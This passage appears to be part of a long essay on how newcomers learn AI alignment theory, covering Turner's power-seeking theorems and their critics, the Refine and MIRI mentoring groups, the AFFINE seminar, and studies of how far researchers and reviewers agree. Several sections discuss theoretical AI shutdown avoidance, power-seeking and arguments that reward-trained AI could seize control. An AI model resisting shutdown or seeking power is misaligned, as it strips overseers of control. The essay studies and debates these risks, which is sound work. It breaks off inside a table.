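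Reviewers at a conference like NeurIPS can check whether the proofs are correct and the results are new, but they can't tell from the proofs whether a neural network will behave like an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues explicitly left that question to future work. Publication at NeurIPS still gave the paper authority with the machine-learning researchers at DeepMind, who presumably wanted to know about the AI systems they were building. The theorems do show that a tendency to avoid shutdown can arise without any human-like instinct for survival, which answers one common objection, but they don't show how often it will arise in practice.

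### Turner's change of mind

While Turner was still developing the theory, another alignment researcher told him that it was a mistake to think about optimal policies at all. The researcher pointed out that a human with the best possible brain for having descendants would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner replied that physicists start with simplified models, such as a perfectly spherical cow, and add realistic details later. The critic answered that Turner's model was more like a cow of infinite weight, which would swallow the hill it was supposed to roll down. Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that the critic had been right, and that ignoring the point was a serious error that made his work much less useful.

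In September 2021, about two months before the conference, Turner told the podcast AXRP (2021) that maximising an objective seemed "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing a safe AI. At that stage he based his case partly on the theorems, arguing that if most objectives reward power-seeking, giving an AI an objective to maximise is a dangerous way to build one.

His later criticism applies to the theorems themselves. In an entry dated 25 July 2022 on his page of mistakes, TurnTrout says he spent "thousands of hours proving theorems" before he realised that trained systems need not try to get reward. During training, reward determines how strongly each experience changes the network. The trained system may never represent the reward at all, let alone pursue it.

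In the candy example, suppose the candy has a reward of 0.6 and the chocolate 0.9. The optimal policy is to wait. But if a learning system happens to take the candy in its first few attempts, training on those rewards makes it more likely to take the candy again, and it may never discover the chocolate. The second paper's result may not help either. If the system takes the candy whatever the other rewards are, changing them doesn't redirect it, so its training procedure isn't retargetable in the way the result requires.

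Turner also tried to explain why he had worked on the theory for so long. In 2019 a colleague suggested that he work out a complete picture of the alignment problem, but he put it off because he didn't feel ready. He preferred problems with clear boundaries, since "it felt good to knock out new theorems". He had started out trying to earn respect, and he thought other people's feedback was a better guide than his own taste. When a passage by a prominent researcher confused him, he assumed the fault was his. He wished he had stopped working on power-seeking much sooner.

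By October 2024, Turner felt "conflicted" about the papers. He wrote on TurnTrout that he was happy and proud when he looked back on the 281 theorems in his thesis, but worried that the first paper was "(potentially) misleading people into thinking optimal policies are practically relevant" to predicting what reinforcement learning will produce.

### Suggestive names

Turner (2024), in *Dreams of AI alignment*, blamed part of the problem on vocabulary. He repeated an old complaint about programmers who call the main loop of a program "understand" and then believe that it understands something. The complaint was that they should call it G0034 instead and see whether they can still convince anyone. Turner thought alignment researchers, himself included, had made the same mistake with words such as "reward" and "optimal". The post doesn't discuss his theorems, but the later version on TurnTrout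 lists "power-seeking" among the misleading terms.

His own paper is a fair test of the complaint. If you replace "power" with "average optimal value", the result is that states with more options have a higher average optimal value under most rearrangements of the rewards. This wording is just as true but sounds much less like a warning about AI taking over the world.

The 2024 post, *Dreams of AI alignment*, also claimed that "a lot of the case for AI accident risk" was a matter of word games, which many readers disputed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked whether this was true of a well-known argument that AI systems trained by reward would eventually seize control. Turner answered that much of that argument did depend on word games and relied heavily on the word "reward". Greenblatt replied that the argument would still hold if the word were replaced with a phrase meaning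 "whatever led to reinforcement". Another commenter had seen these confusions mostly among very junior people, and suspected that they spread because beginners were recruiting other beginners. If so, newcomers are the readers most likely to assume that a theorem proves what its title suggests.

### Does "most" mean "likely"?

Thorstad, who first criticised the theorems in a working paper in November 2024, finds a different gap. Even if an AI has values and acts on them, power would be useful to it in the way that money is useful to most people, who don't rob banks, because they also care about other things. The argument for catastrophe needs an AI that wants power so much that it would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to get it. But power-seeking in the theorems' sense also includes an agent putting itself in a better position to save whales.

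Thorstad's sharpest objection is to how outcomes are counted. Suppose the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. The candy example can go wrong in the same way. If the candy comes in four flavours and each counts as a separate outcome, four of the six outcomes come from taking the candy, so taking it is optimal two times in three and waiting only one.

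One could reply that a sensible agent would see that the flavours are nearly the same and value them almost equally. Thorstad sympathises with that reply, but accepting it means giving up the counting argument, because the conclusion then depends on which differences the agent cares about. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that some rearrangements might be more likely in practice than others, and Thorstad's example shows how much this matters. Researchers can't turn "most reward functions" into a probability unless they know which values training tends to produce.

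Thorstad also cites forthcoming work by Dmitri Gallow, who finds that a superintelligent agent may well favour keeping its options open. But he argues that disempowering people could remove options, for instance by leaving the agent fewer others to interact with.

Turner and Thorstad both think that language models have weakened the older fears. Turner now finds it hard to imagine a robot based on a language model breaking vases because it took an order to clean the room too literally. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible reasons. This answer is good evidence that the model recognises the right answer, but weaker evidence about how a more capable system would act on its own.

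### The case for keeping the theorems

The researcher who had recommended the paper at DeepMind thought that others could build on it to design systems without power-seeking incentives. Turner asked them to imagine someone saying, years later, that alignment might not have been solved without his work on power-seeking. He thought this implausible, but the researcher found it plausible. Another reader connected the theorems to Elliott Thornley's theorems on shutdown, and suggested that both imply that an AI which accepts correction must care about how it acts as well as what results. If that is right, the power-seeking theorems may be more useful for ruling out designs than for predicting what training will produce.

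A commenter on *Dreams of AI alignment* made a broader defence, expecting that advanced systems would eventually maximise something even if today's don't, because an agent with several conflicting desires can satisfy them all better by combining them into one consistent goal. Turner agreed that many such agents would end up roughly like this. He added that they would choose the combined goal based on what they already cared about, so they would reject one if they could see that its results were terrible. He had also written, in his note on the earlier exchange, that the theorems have interesting implications for goals that a system represents internally and plans towards.

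This defends part of the theory against Turner's own criticism, because that part no longer depends on whether the system wants its reward. It doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, because someone still has to say which goals such systems are likely to have, which depends on training.

Turner moved to experiments at the end of 2022, partly because he was tired of arguing online. He became known for steering vectors, which change a language model's output by adding numbers to its internal activity. At Google DeepMind, his team used them to raise a Gemini model's score on a truthfulness test by more than 10%. When a new version of the model came out, ordinary prompting worked so much better that the vectors could no longer beat it, and the project ended. In January 2025 Turner wrote on TurnTrout that he had lost a bet and that Greenblatt had been "more right" than he was. He had worked on the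 power-seeking theory from autumn 2019 to June 2022 without any comparable result he could use to judge whether to stop.

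## Two mentored groups of newcomers, 2022 to 2023

A mentor who regularly sees a newcomer's work can warn early that a project like Turner's is going wrong, provided the mentor's judgment is correct. In 2022, two small groups began working on alignment theory, each with one experienced person as its main source of feedback. Adam Shimi mentored five people at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and Nate Soares mentored a group at MIRI that grew from three people to six.

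### Refine

Shimi modelled his programme, Refine, on start-up incubators. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued that the field needed many more theorists working from different angles, and that existing training tended to prevent this. Beginners who learn from an established researcher pick up that researcher's view of the problem, which makes very different approaches harder to imagine. Those who work alone get almost no feedback, because it comes mainly from other researchers and they usually don't know any. Shimi proposed a "generalist" mentor, at first himself, who could see merits and flaws in almost any approach and would not steer people towards his own.

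Applicants completed a work task, and Shimi looked for people who would keep trying new approaches to a problem until one worked. They did not need advanced mathematics or a background in machine learning. Shimi thought knowing the field could even hold people back by narrowing their sense of which ideas were reasonable. He chose Paul Bricman, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Chin Ze Shen. Two of the five already knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and only one was fairly new to it. The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for Refine, had also given Gietelink Oldenziel one of its 2019 grants for theorists.

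Refine ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. The plan was to spend two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers can know anything, then ten weeks repeating a cycle. Each participant proposed an idea and discussed with Shimi its assumptions, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If they saw a way to improve it, they kept working on it. Otherwise they wrote up what they had learned and started on a new one.

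On occasional "blog post days", everyone tried to publish something. *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* explains that the main purpose was to get feedback. The participants were concentrating on producing ideas and would not work much on making them readable until October. Until then, probably few people besides Shimi could judge most of the ideas.

The group published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Ruby and Bagiński list several in *Refine*, including one on testing alignment proposals against risk scenarios and one on treating AI safety as an ordinary problem in safety engineering. After the first week of reading and discussion, a participant from the oil and gas industry wrote that they had missed the central problem until then, despite a course and all the usual introductions. Engineers in that industry list specific failures and estimate how likely each one is, so the participant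 had been looking for the particular accident that would kill everyone. The post showed progress for a newcomer but was far from a new research agenda, and it ended with the participant still "highly uncertain" of having understood.

### None out of five

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, posted in November 2022, Shimi wrote that the programme had aimed to produce researchers with "their own radically different agendas", like Paul Christiano or Vanessa Kosoy. By that standard, he counted no successes among the five participants. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow, and one felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly.

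Shimi blamed his own choices for much of this. He had advertised on websites and chat servers for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and he couldn't expect to find a linguist or a sociologist there. Every participant was weak at one or more things that independent theorists need to do, such as generating ideas or coping with the strain of working alone. He had also spent much of the time on two ideas of his own. In hindsight, he would have started by giving exercises, going over existing research and finding as many holes as possible in people's models of alignment.

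Other evidence was more favourable. All five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. Other researchers were negative, but Shimi gave the praise extra weight because people in the field are usually critical. Some participants, however, had worked in alignment before they arrived and may already have understood the problem, which weakens that argument. Five established researchers, including Kosoy and John Wentworth, had agreed to assess the work of at least a few participants, but the retrospective doesn't report what each of them thought.

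Someone who later discussed the programme with Shimi thought his standard "a bit harsh". They argued that even if a programme does everything right, very few participants will find a new direction and most successes will be variations on existing ones, and that three months was clearly too short. Arithmetic supports the objection. If each of the five participants had a 10% chance of producing a radically new agenda, which would be remarkable in three months, all five would still fail 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). With a 20% chance each, all five would fail about a third of the time. Shimi's result is therefore strong evidence only against something like a 50% success rate, which nobody should have expected.

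One merit of the standard was that Shimi announced it in advance and then applied it to his own programme. Another commenter preferred to ask whether established researchers thought the participants were on their way to promising new directions. That test is more realistic for three months of work, but it again lets established researchers decide, and Shimi had been trying to reduce their influence.

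Shimi decided against a second cohort, partly because doing it properly would take more effort. SERI MATS, which pairs beginners with established alignment researchers, was growing and seemed open to using some of his ideas. He also came to distrust the goal of training people to find new approaches, because it leaves the hardest question, what to do about alignment, to the next generation. He had a plan for working on that question directly, and thought he was worse at training people than almost anyone else he knew who did it. When a reader asked whether similar programmes had published their results, Shimi did not know of any that had, so it was unclear whether none out of five was unusual.

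### Four hours a day, one week in six

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is an online dialogue in which four members of Soares's group describe how it went. Thomas Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett started in September 2022. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined from SERI MATS around January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen in May. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and none of the others had more than a year and a half of research experience.

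Soares talked to the group for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. That is 20 hours over a five-day week, or an average of more than three hours a week, which is a lot of a senior researcher's time. But if the group went in a wrong direction just after he left, five weeks could pass before he corrected it. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said that would be more of a burden for him. A text channel stayed open between visits but was less useful.

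The first goal was to characterise the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a failure in which an AI system's abilities carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. Barnett recalled that the group began by asking how various alignment proposals would fail in this way. It then tried to understand Soares's view of the problem, which led it towards a theory of how idealised agents think and pursue goals. Barnett later got the impression that Soares had regarded this as the goal all along, but didn't remember it that way. Barnett guessed, among other possibilities, that Soares had wanted to test the group's research taste by seeing whether it would find good directions by itself. Barnett thought such a test partly fair, but would have liked to know about it.

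For most of the year, the group repeatedly took up a problem, found it intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it after anywhere from a few days to a few months. Kwa felt they learned very little from these attempts.

### Secrecy

Soares kept most of his more detailed ideas from the people he was mentoring. This caution went back to 2018, when MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Under that policy, MIRI would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because somebody expected a specific benefit to safety.

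Soares gave several reasons for the policy when he announced it. Explaining half-formed ideas took time, and he doubted that outsiders gained much from them. He also worried that learning how to build a safe AI might help people build a more powerful one, and gave two examples from mathematics to show when it would. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors, which makes calculations more reliable but no faster, so publishing a safety insight like it would be harmless. But probability theory helped people invent modern machine learning, and nobody could tell in advance which of the two an insight would resemble. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding whole lines of thought for this reason, and said they thought more freely in closed rooms, where they could have an idea first and decide later whether to share it.

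Soares expected the drawbacks to be "substantial". He hoped to offset some of the added difficulty of assessing recruits, but he thought MIRI probably couldn't make up for getting less feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere.

Four years later, MIRI's policy hurt newcomers. As Kwa described the rules, members could share their own ideas outside the group but needed Soares's approval to share his. In practice they could hardly separate the two, since the project was meant to teach them Soares's way of thinking. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about where each insight had come from, which discouraged them from sharing at all. The policy gave the group more to worry about, although MIRI had meant it to free researchers from this kind of worry.

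Soares remembered the rules differently. In the discussion that followed, he said he had made the agreement with Hebbar, and that the others owed their discretion to Hebbar's judgement, not to him. He had tried to tell the whole team this, perhaps without success. A member of the group then clarified that Soares had insisted on secrecy in only a couple of cases.

That member also estimated a roughly 15% chance that Soares's way of thinking would help people build more capable AI. If it would, they put the chance of it spreading to those people at about 15% if the group was careful, and 50% if the group talked to lots of people without publishing. Multiplying these gives a risk of a little over 2% with care and 7.5% without it, so talking freely would have added about five percentage points.

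When the group finally talked to another alignment researcher, the researcher pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them sooner. The main one was that the group's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to be left. Soares had similarly told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that MIRI's most interesting results were easy discoveries in unusual directions.

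Kwa's explanation for why Soares withheld his detailed ideas is also discouraging for newcomers. Soares saw some benefit in sharing them, but he thought good researchers could manage without them and this group was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk. If a mentor gives less help to people he expects to fail, their failure is weaker evidence about their ability. Kwa wasn't sure full access would have changed the result, but thought it would have improved the group's chances.

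### Two intuitions in tension

Soares wanted to teach the skill of deconfusion, MIRI's term for making a muddled question clear enough to think about. As Kwa described it, a researcher starts with conflicting intuitions that something is possible and that it is impossible, then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict goes away.

The group practised on the problem of free will. In the example, Asher drives past a cliff on the way to work and doesn't swerve. Asher feels that swerving was possible, but in a deterministic universe only one thing could have happened. Soares had raised the same puzzle in his guide to MIRI's research, about a program that must weigh up actions it will never take. Kwa first thought the word "could" was simply causing confusion, and he found nothing exciting in that. He explained in a later comment that someone who separates the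 two meanings and moves on has ended an argument about a word, but is no closer to a theory of how an agent should choose. To reach that theory, a person has to keep feeling the pull of both intuitions long enough to spell out what each assumes.

Kwa thought that MIRI's decision theory might have started this way, from Newcomb's problem. A player can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking both seems right, because the player gets $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. But players who take both nearly always leave with $1,000, while those who take only the closed box nearly always get $1 million. On Kwa's account, theorists resolved the conflict by deciding that doing well mattered more than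 following rules of choice that merely seemed rational.

A rocket puzzle discussed under the dialogue shows how much easier it is to judge work when people can check the answer. Hydrogen and oxygen release the most energy per kilogram when an engine burns 8 kilograms of oxygen with each kilogram of hydrogen. Yet engines seem to get the most push from each kilogram of fuel and oxygen at a ratio nearer 4 to 1, which releases about 10% less energy. One reader worked out that the 8-to-1 flame is so hot that some of the water it produces breaks apart, which wastes energy. Another, who had studied rocket design, thought it mattered more that spare hydrogen makes the exhaust gas lighter. They could settle how much each effect matters with published measurements and a NASA program that simulates combustion. Soares's group had no comparable way to check its answers to questions about agents.

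Kwa became more confident at working through cases, but never learned how to find a promising pair of intuitions. When other members shared theirs, he wrote, "they either seem dumb or inscrutable".

Gillen gave the fullest example of working through cases. He wanted the simplest model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. In Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, each hypothesis is a complete and separate description of the world, so a goal written in terms of one may mean nothing in another. Gillen instead gave the agent a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. For example, an agent might want a room to be warm and know only that switching on the heater usually warms it. If it learns that the heater burns oil from a tank, it can replace that one connection with a more detailed piece of the diagram. The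 variable for the room being warm doesn't change, so the goal keeps its meaning.

Barnett then pointed out that this agent didn't seem able to plan to gather evidence. To see why such planning is hard, suppose the tank is equally likely to be full or empty. A warm room is worth 10, a delivery of oil is worth -4, and reading the gauge is worth -1.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Switch on the heater and hope | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
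| Order oil without looking | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Read the gauge, then order oil only if the tank is empty | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 7 |

Reading the gauge is worthwhile only because the agent's later action will depend on the reading. An agent that treats its later action as fixed sees only the penalty of 1. To see the benefit, it must model itself deciding later, with information it doesn't yet have. Gillen and the others patched their model, worked through more examples, found new faults and patched it again. This led them to the question of how an agent should reason about its own future reasoning, which had motivated some of MIRI's earlier work, including logical induction.

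Gillen acknowledged that none of this was new to other people and that many problems remained. Gillen ran into MIRI's question while trying to build something else, which is modest evidence that the question was a natural one. The evidence would be stronger if Gillen had not been working at MIRI at the time. The example also shows how newcomers can get feedback without a mentor. Once the model was concrete, Barnett could find a fault in it without asking Soares. Gillen found that the hardest step was building a model small enough to work through on paper, and that until then every problem looked small and easy to fix.

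### Four accounts of one group

| Member | Time in the group | On the problems | On the mentoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | September 2022 to September 2023, part-time after March | Too few were concrete, which led to a "severe lack of feedback loops" | Frustrating, but he learned to think more concretely about cognition |
| Barnett | From September 2022 | The group often lost months on work that Soares did not find promising | Uncomfortable at times, but it gave a much clearer view of why proposals fail |
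| Gillen | From May 2023 | Making vague problems concrete was the skill they were there to learn | "Incredibly valuable" in the last few months |
| Hebbar | From September 2022 | Concrete enough to work on, though not formally defined | Led to a direction, begun in late June 2023, that still seemed promising |

The accounts differ partly because the members got different mentoring. Barnett noticed a sharp improvement around June 2023, when the group finally understood what Soares wanted and concentrated on learning particular research methods. Barnett, who was there throughout, thought this came "too little, too late". Gillen had joined only about a month before the improvement, and Hebbar's promising direction dates from the same time. Kwa had gone part-time in March and believed that Gillen and Hebbar had more meetings with Soares than he did.

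They also disagreed about how to learn. Gillen found it odd to complain about a lack of concrete problems when the aim was to learn how to produce them. Kwa replied that people should practise a skill on tasks they can manage at least half the time, and that the group's tasks were far harder than that. Both can be right, since Gillen next planned to practise on easier problems of the same kind, including toy problems with simple forms of self-reference.

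Hebbar said that if a problem is not yet formal, one person can have a good enough sense of it to make progress but be unable to convey that sense to anyone else. This may well be true, but it means that even a teammate can't tell a real insight from an illusion until the work produces something more definite. By September 2023, Hebbar was still excited by the problem but said it was not close to a formal definition.

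None of the three who discussed the group's results called the project a success. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed", Barnett was disappointed by the lack of progress, and Gillen called it a failure "by the standard of actually solving any part of alignment", though he found the experience strongly positive.

### Soares's reply

Kwa's clearest example of poor feedback began when he asked Soares which projects outside the main direction Soares would approve of. They came up with two. One was to build a system with understandable internals that could solve Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The other was to find out how neural networks transfer a style from one thing to another. Kwa worked on both occasionally over several months but made little progress. When he asked Soares for advice, he learned that Soares was not very excited about either.

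The group wrote the dialogue without Soares and then asked for his comments. He warned that he had only skimmed it, but thought it left out how the project had begun. Hebbar had shown him some attempts to think about the sharp left turn, which Soares found unpersuasive but more concrete than most. When Hebbar suggested that he mentor a group, Soares said he was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much of his own attention. They settled for occasional attention as a "sad/grudging shot". Soares thought this explained much of what would otherwise look like unforced errors. He added that he had not shared the hopes behind the project.

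Soares also remembered the side projects differently. He recalled Kwa repeatedly asking whether he could learn these abstract skills by studying the insides of a small language model. Soares had answered that he didn't see how, but that Kwa should go ahead if he felt he could learn something from it. Soares wanted to teach, among other things, how to follow one's own curiosity and learn from the results. He said that if he had known how to solve alignment with experiments like that, he would have been doing them himself.

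In both versions, Soares doubted that the projects were relevant and left the choice to Kwa. Soares remembered expressing these doubts at the start, but Kwa remembered learning of them only months later. Kwa had asked what Soares would approve of, so he may have mistaken permission for approval. Following one's curiosity is good advice when the results will show whether the choice was a mistake. Here the results could show whether a system solved the puzzles, but only Soares could say whether that mattered for alignment.

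Kwa did not think the group would have done better alone. The project's purpose was to learn Soares's views and style, and without him nothing would have set the group apart from other junior researchers. Kwa had known from the beginning that Soares would have little time. He wrote that he felt annoyed or angry but not very resentful, because Soares had acted rationally given his views.

### What the newcomers paid and gained

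Besides time, the newcomers lost some of their willingness to disagree. According to Kwa, Soares looked distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood or taken a mistaken approach, so the group learned to object less. Kwa disagreed with him on many points and thought he could be persuaded on about a third of them, but was afraid to bring them all up. Barnett found these conversations difficult in the same way. This is a serious loss in a group that depends on one person's judgement, because the mentor can't answer objections he never hears. The members also had little finished work to show a future employer.

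They mostly gained understanding. Barnett could now put on a "Nate-hat" and explain why a given proposal would fail, and felt like "much less of an idiot" about alignment. A sceptic could object that someone whose only feedback comes from a mentor could learn to predict the mentor's verdicts and feel the same growth in understanding. The human simulator in the Alignment Research Center's contest similarly learns to predict what a person will say instead of what is true. Barnett seemed aware of this problem, and was stepping back from the project to work out "what I actually believe". Kwa said that Soares's essay on the sharp left turn had once seemed vague and now felt natural, but that he was still less than 80% confident in its main claim. Both could therefore tell Soares's view apart from their own, which is better than simply deferring to him.

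Kwa concluded that theory of this kind needs people with several years of research experience, and started looking for projects with better feedback. As a warning against relying on theory, he cited the structure of DNA, which biologists found with X-ray images after others had failed to explain how life works by reasoning alone. A reader trained in neuroscience replied that Erwin Schrödinger had worked out in 1944 that the hereditary material must have a stable but non-repeating structure, and that the discoverers of DNA's structure credited him with guiding their search. The reader argued that researchers don't know which facts to collect without a theory. The example supports both of them, since the discoverers knew what to look for partly because of Schrödinger's reasoning but needed the images to find the actual structure.

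### The AFFINE seminar

In AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), a new group of organisers asked donors for $179,520 to run a month-long seminar in a Czech chateau. They wanted participants to understand the hardest parts of the alignment problem, and said they expected no promising research within the month. They wrote that the problem was slippery and had "difficult feedback loops with reality".

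Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, said that the organisers had no model of how to do it. The people he taught avoided the hard problem by studying linear algebra or other people's papers, where it was at least clear what to do. Mateusz Bagiński, who led the project, answered that participants first needed to know the existing work to see which lines of thought fail and why. He expected that most of them would not acquire the research skills Mayer had in mind, even with a lot of effort. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had spent about seven years at MIRI and had once mentored Bagiński, recommended funding the seminar and a year-long fellowship to follow it. He wrote that learning to approach alignment probably takes several years with "sparse but non-zero feedback", and that researchers have to construct that feedback themselves by looking for flaws in their own ideas.

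A private donor paid for the seminar, which AFFINE scheduled from 28 April to 28 May 2026 and thirty participants attended. Linda Linsefors, who had been through Refine, was one of the mentors. The organisers thought that there were too few good mentors and that following a single one discourages independence, so they asked participants to teach each other. Participants used an app to list the topics they could explain, and anyone could book a session with them. Teaching tests understanding reasonably well because a listener's questions soon expose gaps, but it is less likely to expose a mistake that everyone in the room shares.

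According to *AFFINE a retrospective*, the organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on their output, but the participants didn't believe it. They had some reason to doubt it, since AFFINE had announced that it would pick about ten of them for the fellowship if it could raise the money. One participant recalled that halfway through, the organisers called a compulsory meeting and told everyone to stop trying to produce presentable work. The organisers eventually found that it helped to say directly that they wanted people to look "in the right type of direction", a kind of clarity that Soares's group had waited months for.

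A month after the seminar, participants gave it 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on how they understood alignment. Such ratings can't show whether anyone learned to do research. Refine's participants had also recommended their programme, which its own organiser scored at zero out of five. The seminar's organisers gave the ratings little weight too. They said they most wanted participants to think freely without worrying about output, and that they couldn't measure this.

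AFFINE plans a second seminar for January 2027, and its organisers intend to study MIRI's old workshops for ideas. They want each participant to have a particular mentor, and they want to add workshops on the builder-breaker game from the Alignment Research Center's contest. The game lets participants show each other exactly where an idea fails without waiting for a mentor's next visit.

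## How far experienced safety researchers agree

A mentor's research taste is worth learning only if it is usually right, and psychologists have studied how people in other professions develop reliable intuitions. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions worked. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's environment must be regular enough for visible signs to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those signs.

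### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers later identified the signs the nurses had used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. In a long-running study, experts forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that such events are too complex for anyone to predict.

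Most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts but bad at judging signs of fraud. An earlier review they cite found real expertise in mathematicians and chess masters, but poor performance in college admissions officers and people who select staff.

Alignment theorists probably have fractionated expertise too. They get feedback on validity, because a colleague can show them the gap in a proof they had accepted. They have had almost no feedback on relevance, because nobody has yet built the kind of AI system the theory is for. The first condition may also fail, because an early paper may contain no sign of whether it will be useful. If so, even someone who has thought about the problem for 20 years has had no chance to learn to predict which papers will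 be.

Choosing promising people is a little easier to learn, because a funder can see within a few years what they have done. But this feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who felt patients' tongues to predict which of them would get typhoid. He was often right because he was infecting them with his unwashed hands. A funder in a small field could make a milder version of this mistake. The newcomers it chooses get money, mentors and readers, so they will probably achieve more than those it rejects, even if it chose them at random.

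A judge's confidence is also weak evidence that the judgment is right. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do. The training school's results showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but his feeling of confidence persisted. Researchers in Klein's field usually identify experts by asking their peers, but they also require evidence that the peers' opinions reflect successful performance. Eigen-evaluation in alignment theory relies on peers' opinions without that evidence.

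### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Nobody can yet check researchers' taste against results, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study of whether AI models can judge safety research, measured how far researchers agree with each other. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience took part. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1, for a typical language-model idea, to 5, for one worthy of a full-time safety researcher, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. After scoring alone, they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

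Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the other pair, who had not joined that discussion. People choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

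Only the 68% is clearly better than chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, but it may have helped the researchers recognise which of their judgements deserved confidence. Averaging the two partners' original scores produced 57% agreement, so the conversations seem to have added something beyond averaging. The evidence for this is thin, because the 68% comes from 58 comparisons, 30 of which test one researcher's preferences, and three of the ten researchers contributed none.

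To build their benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion and that matched a gap of at least two points between that researcher's scores for the two proposals. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated agreement at 77%. For many pairs, no researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals, so they combined scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. But four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and without them the estimate falls to about 70%.

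The 77% therefore describes cases that Baig and colleagues selected for being clear. The 53% better reflects the situation of a newcomer who sends a proposal to whoever has time to read it.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used an AI model to classify 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
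| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreadings, confusing text or questions about earlier work. Careful reading and a literature search could settle many of these, but the researchers had six minutes per proposal (90 minutes for each set of 15), plus four minutes each for discussion. The two largest causes, which account for 44% of the disagreements, are harder to remove because they depend on the researchers' beliefs about future AI systems and about what matters most in research.

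### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement of 53%, though close to chance, is compatible with the researchers having some skill. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each researcher independently picks it 62% of the time. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 53% of the time. However, the 53% comes from only about 330 comparisons, so researchers with no skill could easily have produced it too.

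High agreement among researchers would not prove that their judgments are accurate. If ten researchers had all learned from the same mentors to admire the same kind of project, they might agree 90% of the time and still be right only half the time.

The proposals may also have been too similar in quality for anyone to rank reliably. Baig and colleagues had the model draft 80 proposals for each question, then used AI models, with some human feedback, to select the three best and polish them. About 72% of all scores were 2s or 3s, and only 2% were 5s. Agreement on proposals for the same question rose to 83% when the researcher had scored them at least two points apart, though this is based on only 18 comparisons.

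All the proposals were for experiments that two people could finish in four months, so the study didn't test anyone's judgement of theory. Researchers might agree less about theory, because they can't expect a result to settle the matter, or they might agree more if a proposal contained a proof they could check. The ten raters were also less experienced than the people who judged early alignment theory, and a rater with six months in the field was nearly a newcomer. Senior researchers might agree more often, but MIRI's staff and Open Philanthropy's advisers still disagreed about MIRI's agenda after years of conversation.

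### Two committees for the same papers

Reviewers in an established field also disagree a lot. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, the conference that published Alex Turner's theorems, sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who organised the first experiment, reanalysed its results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) covers the second.

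| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
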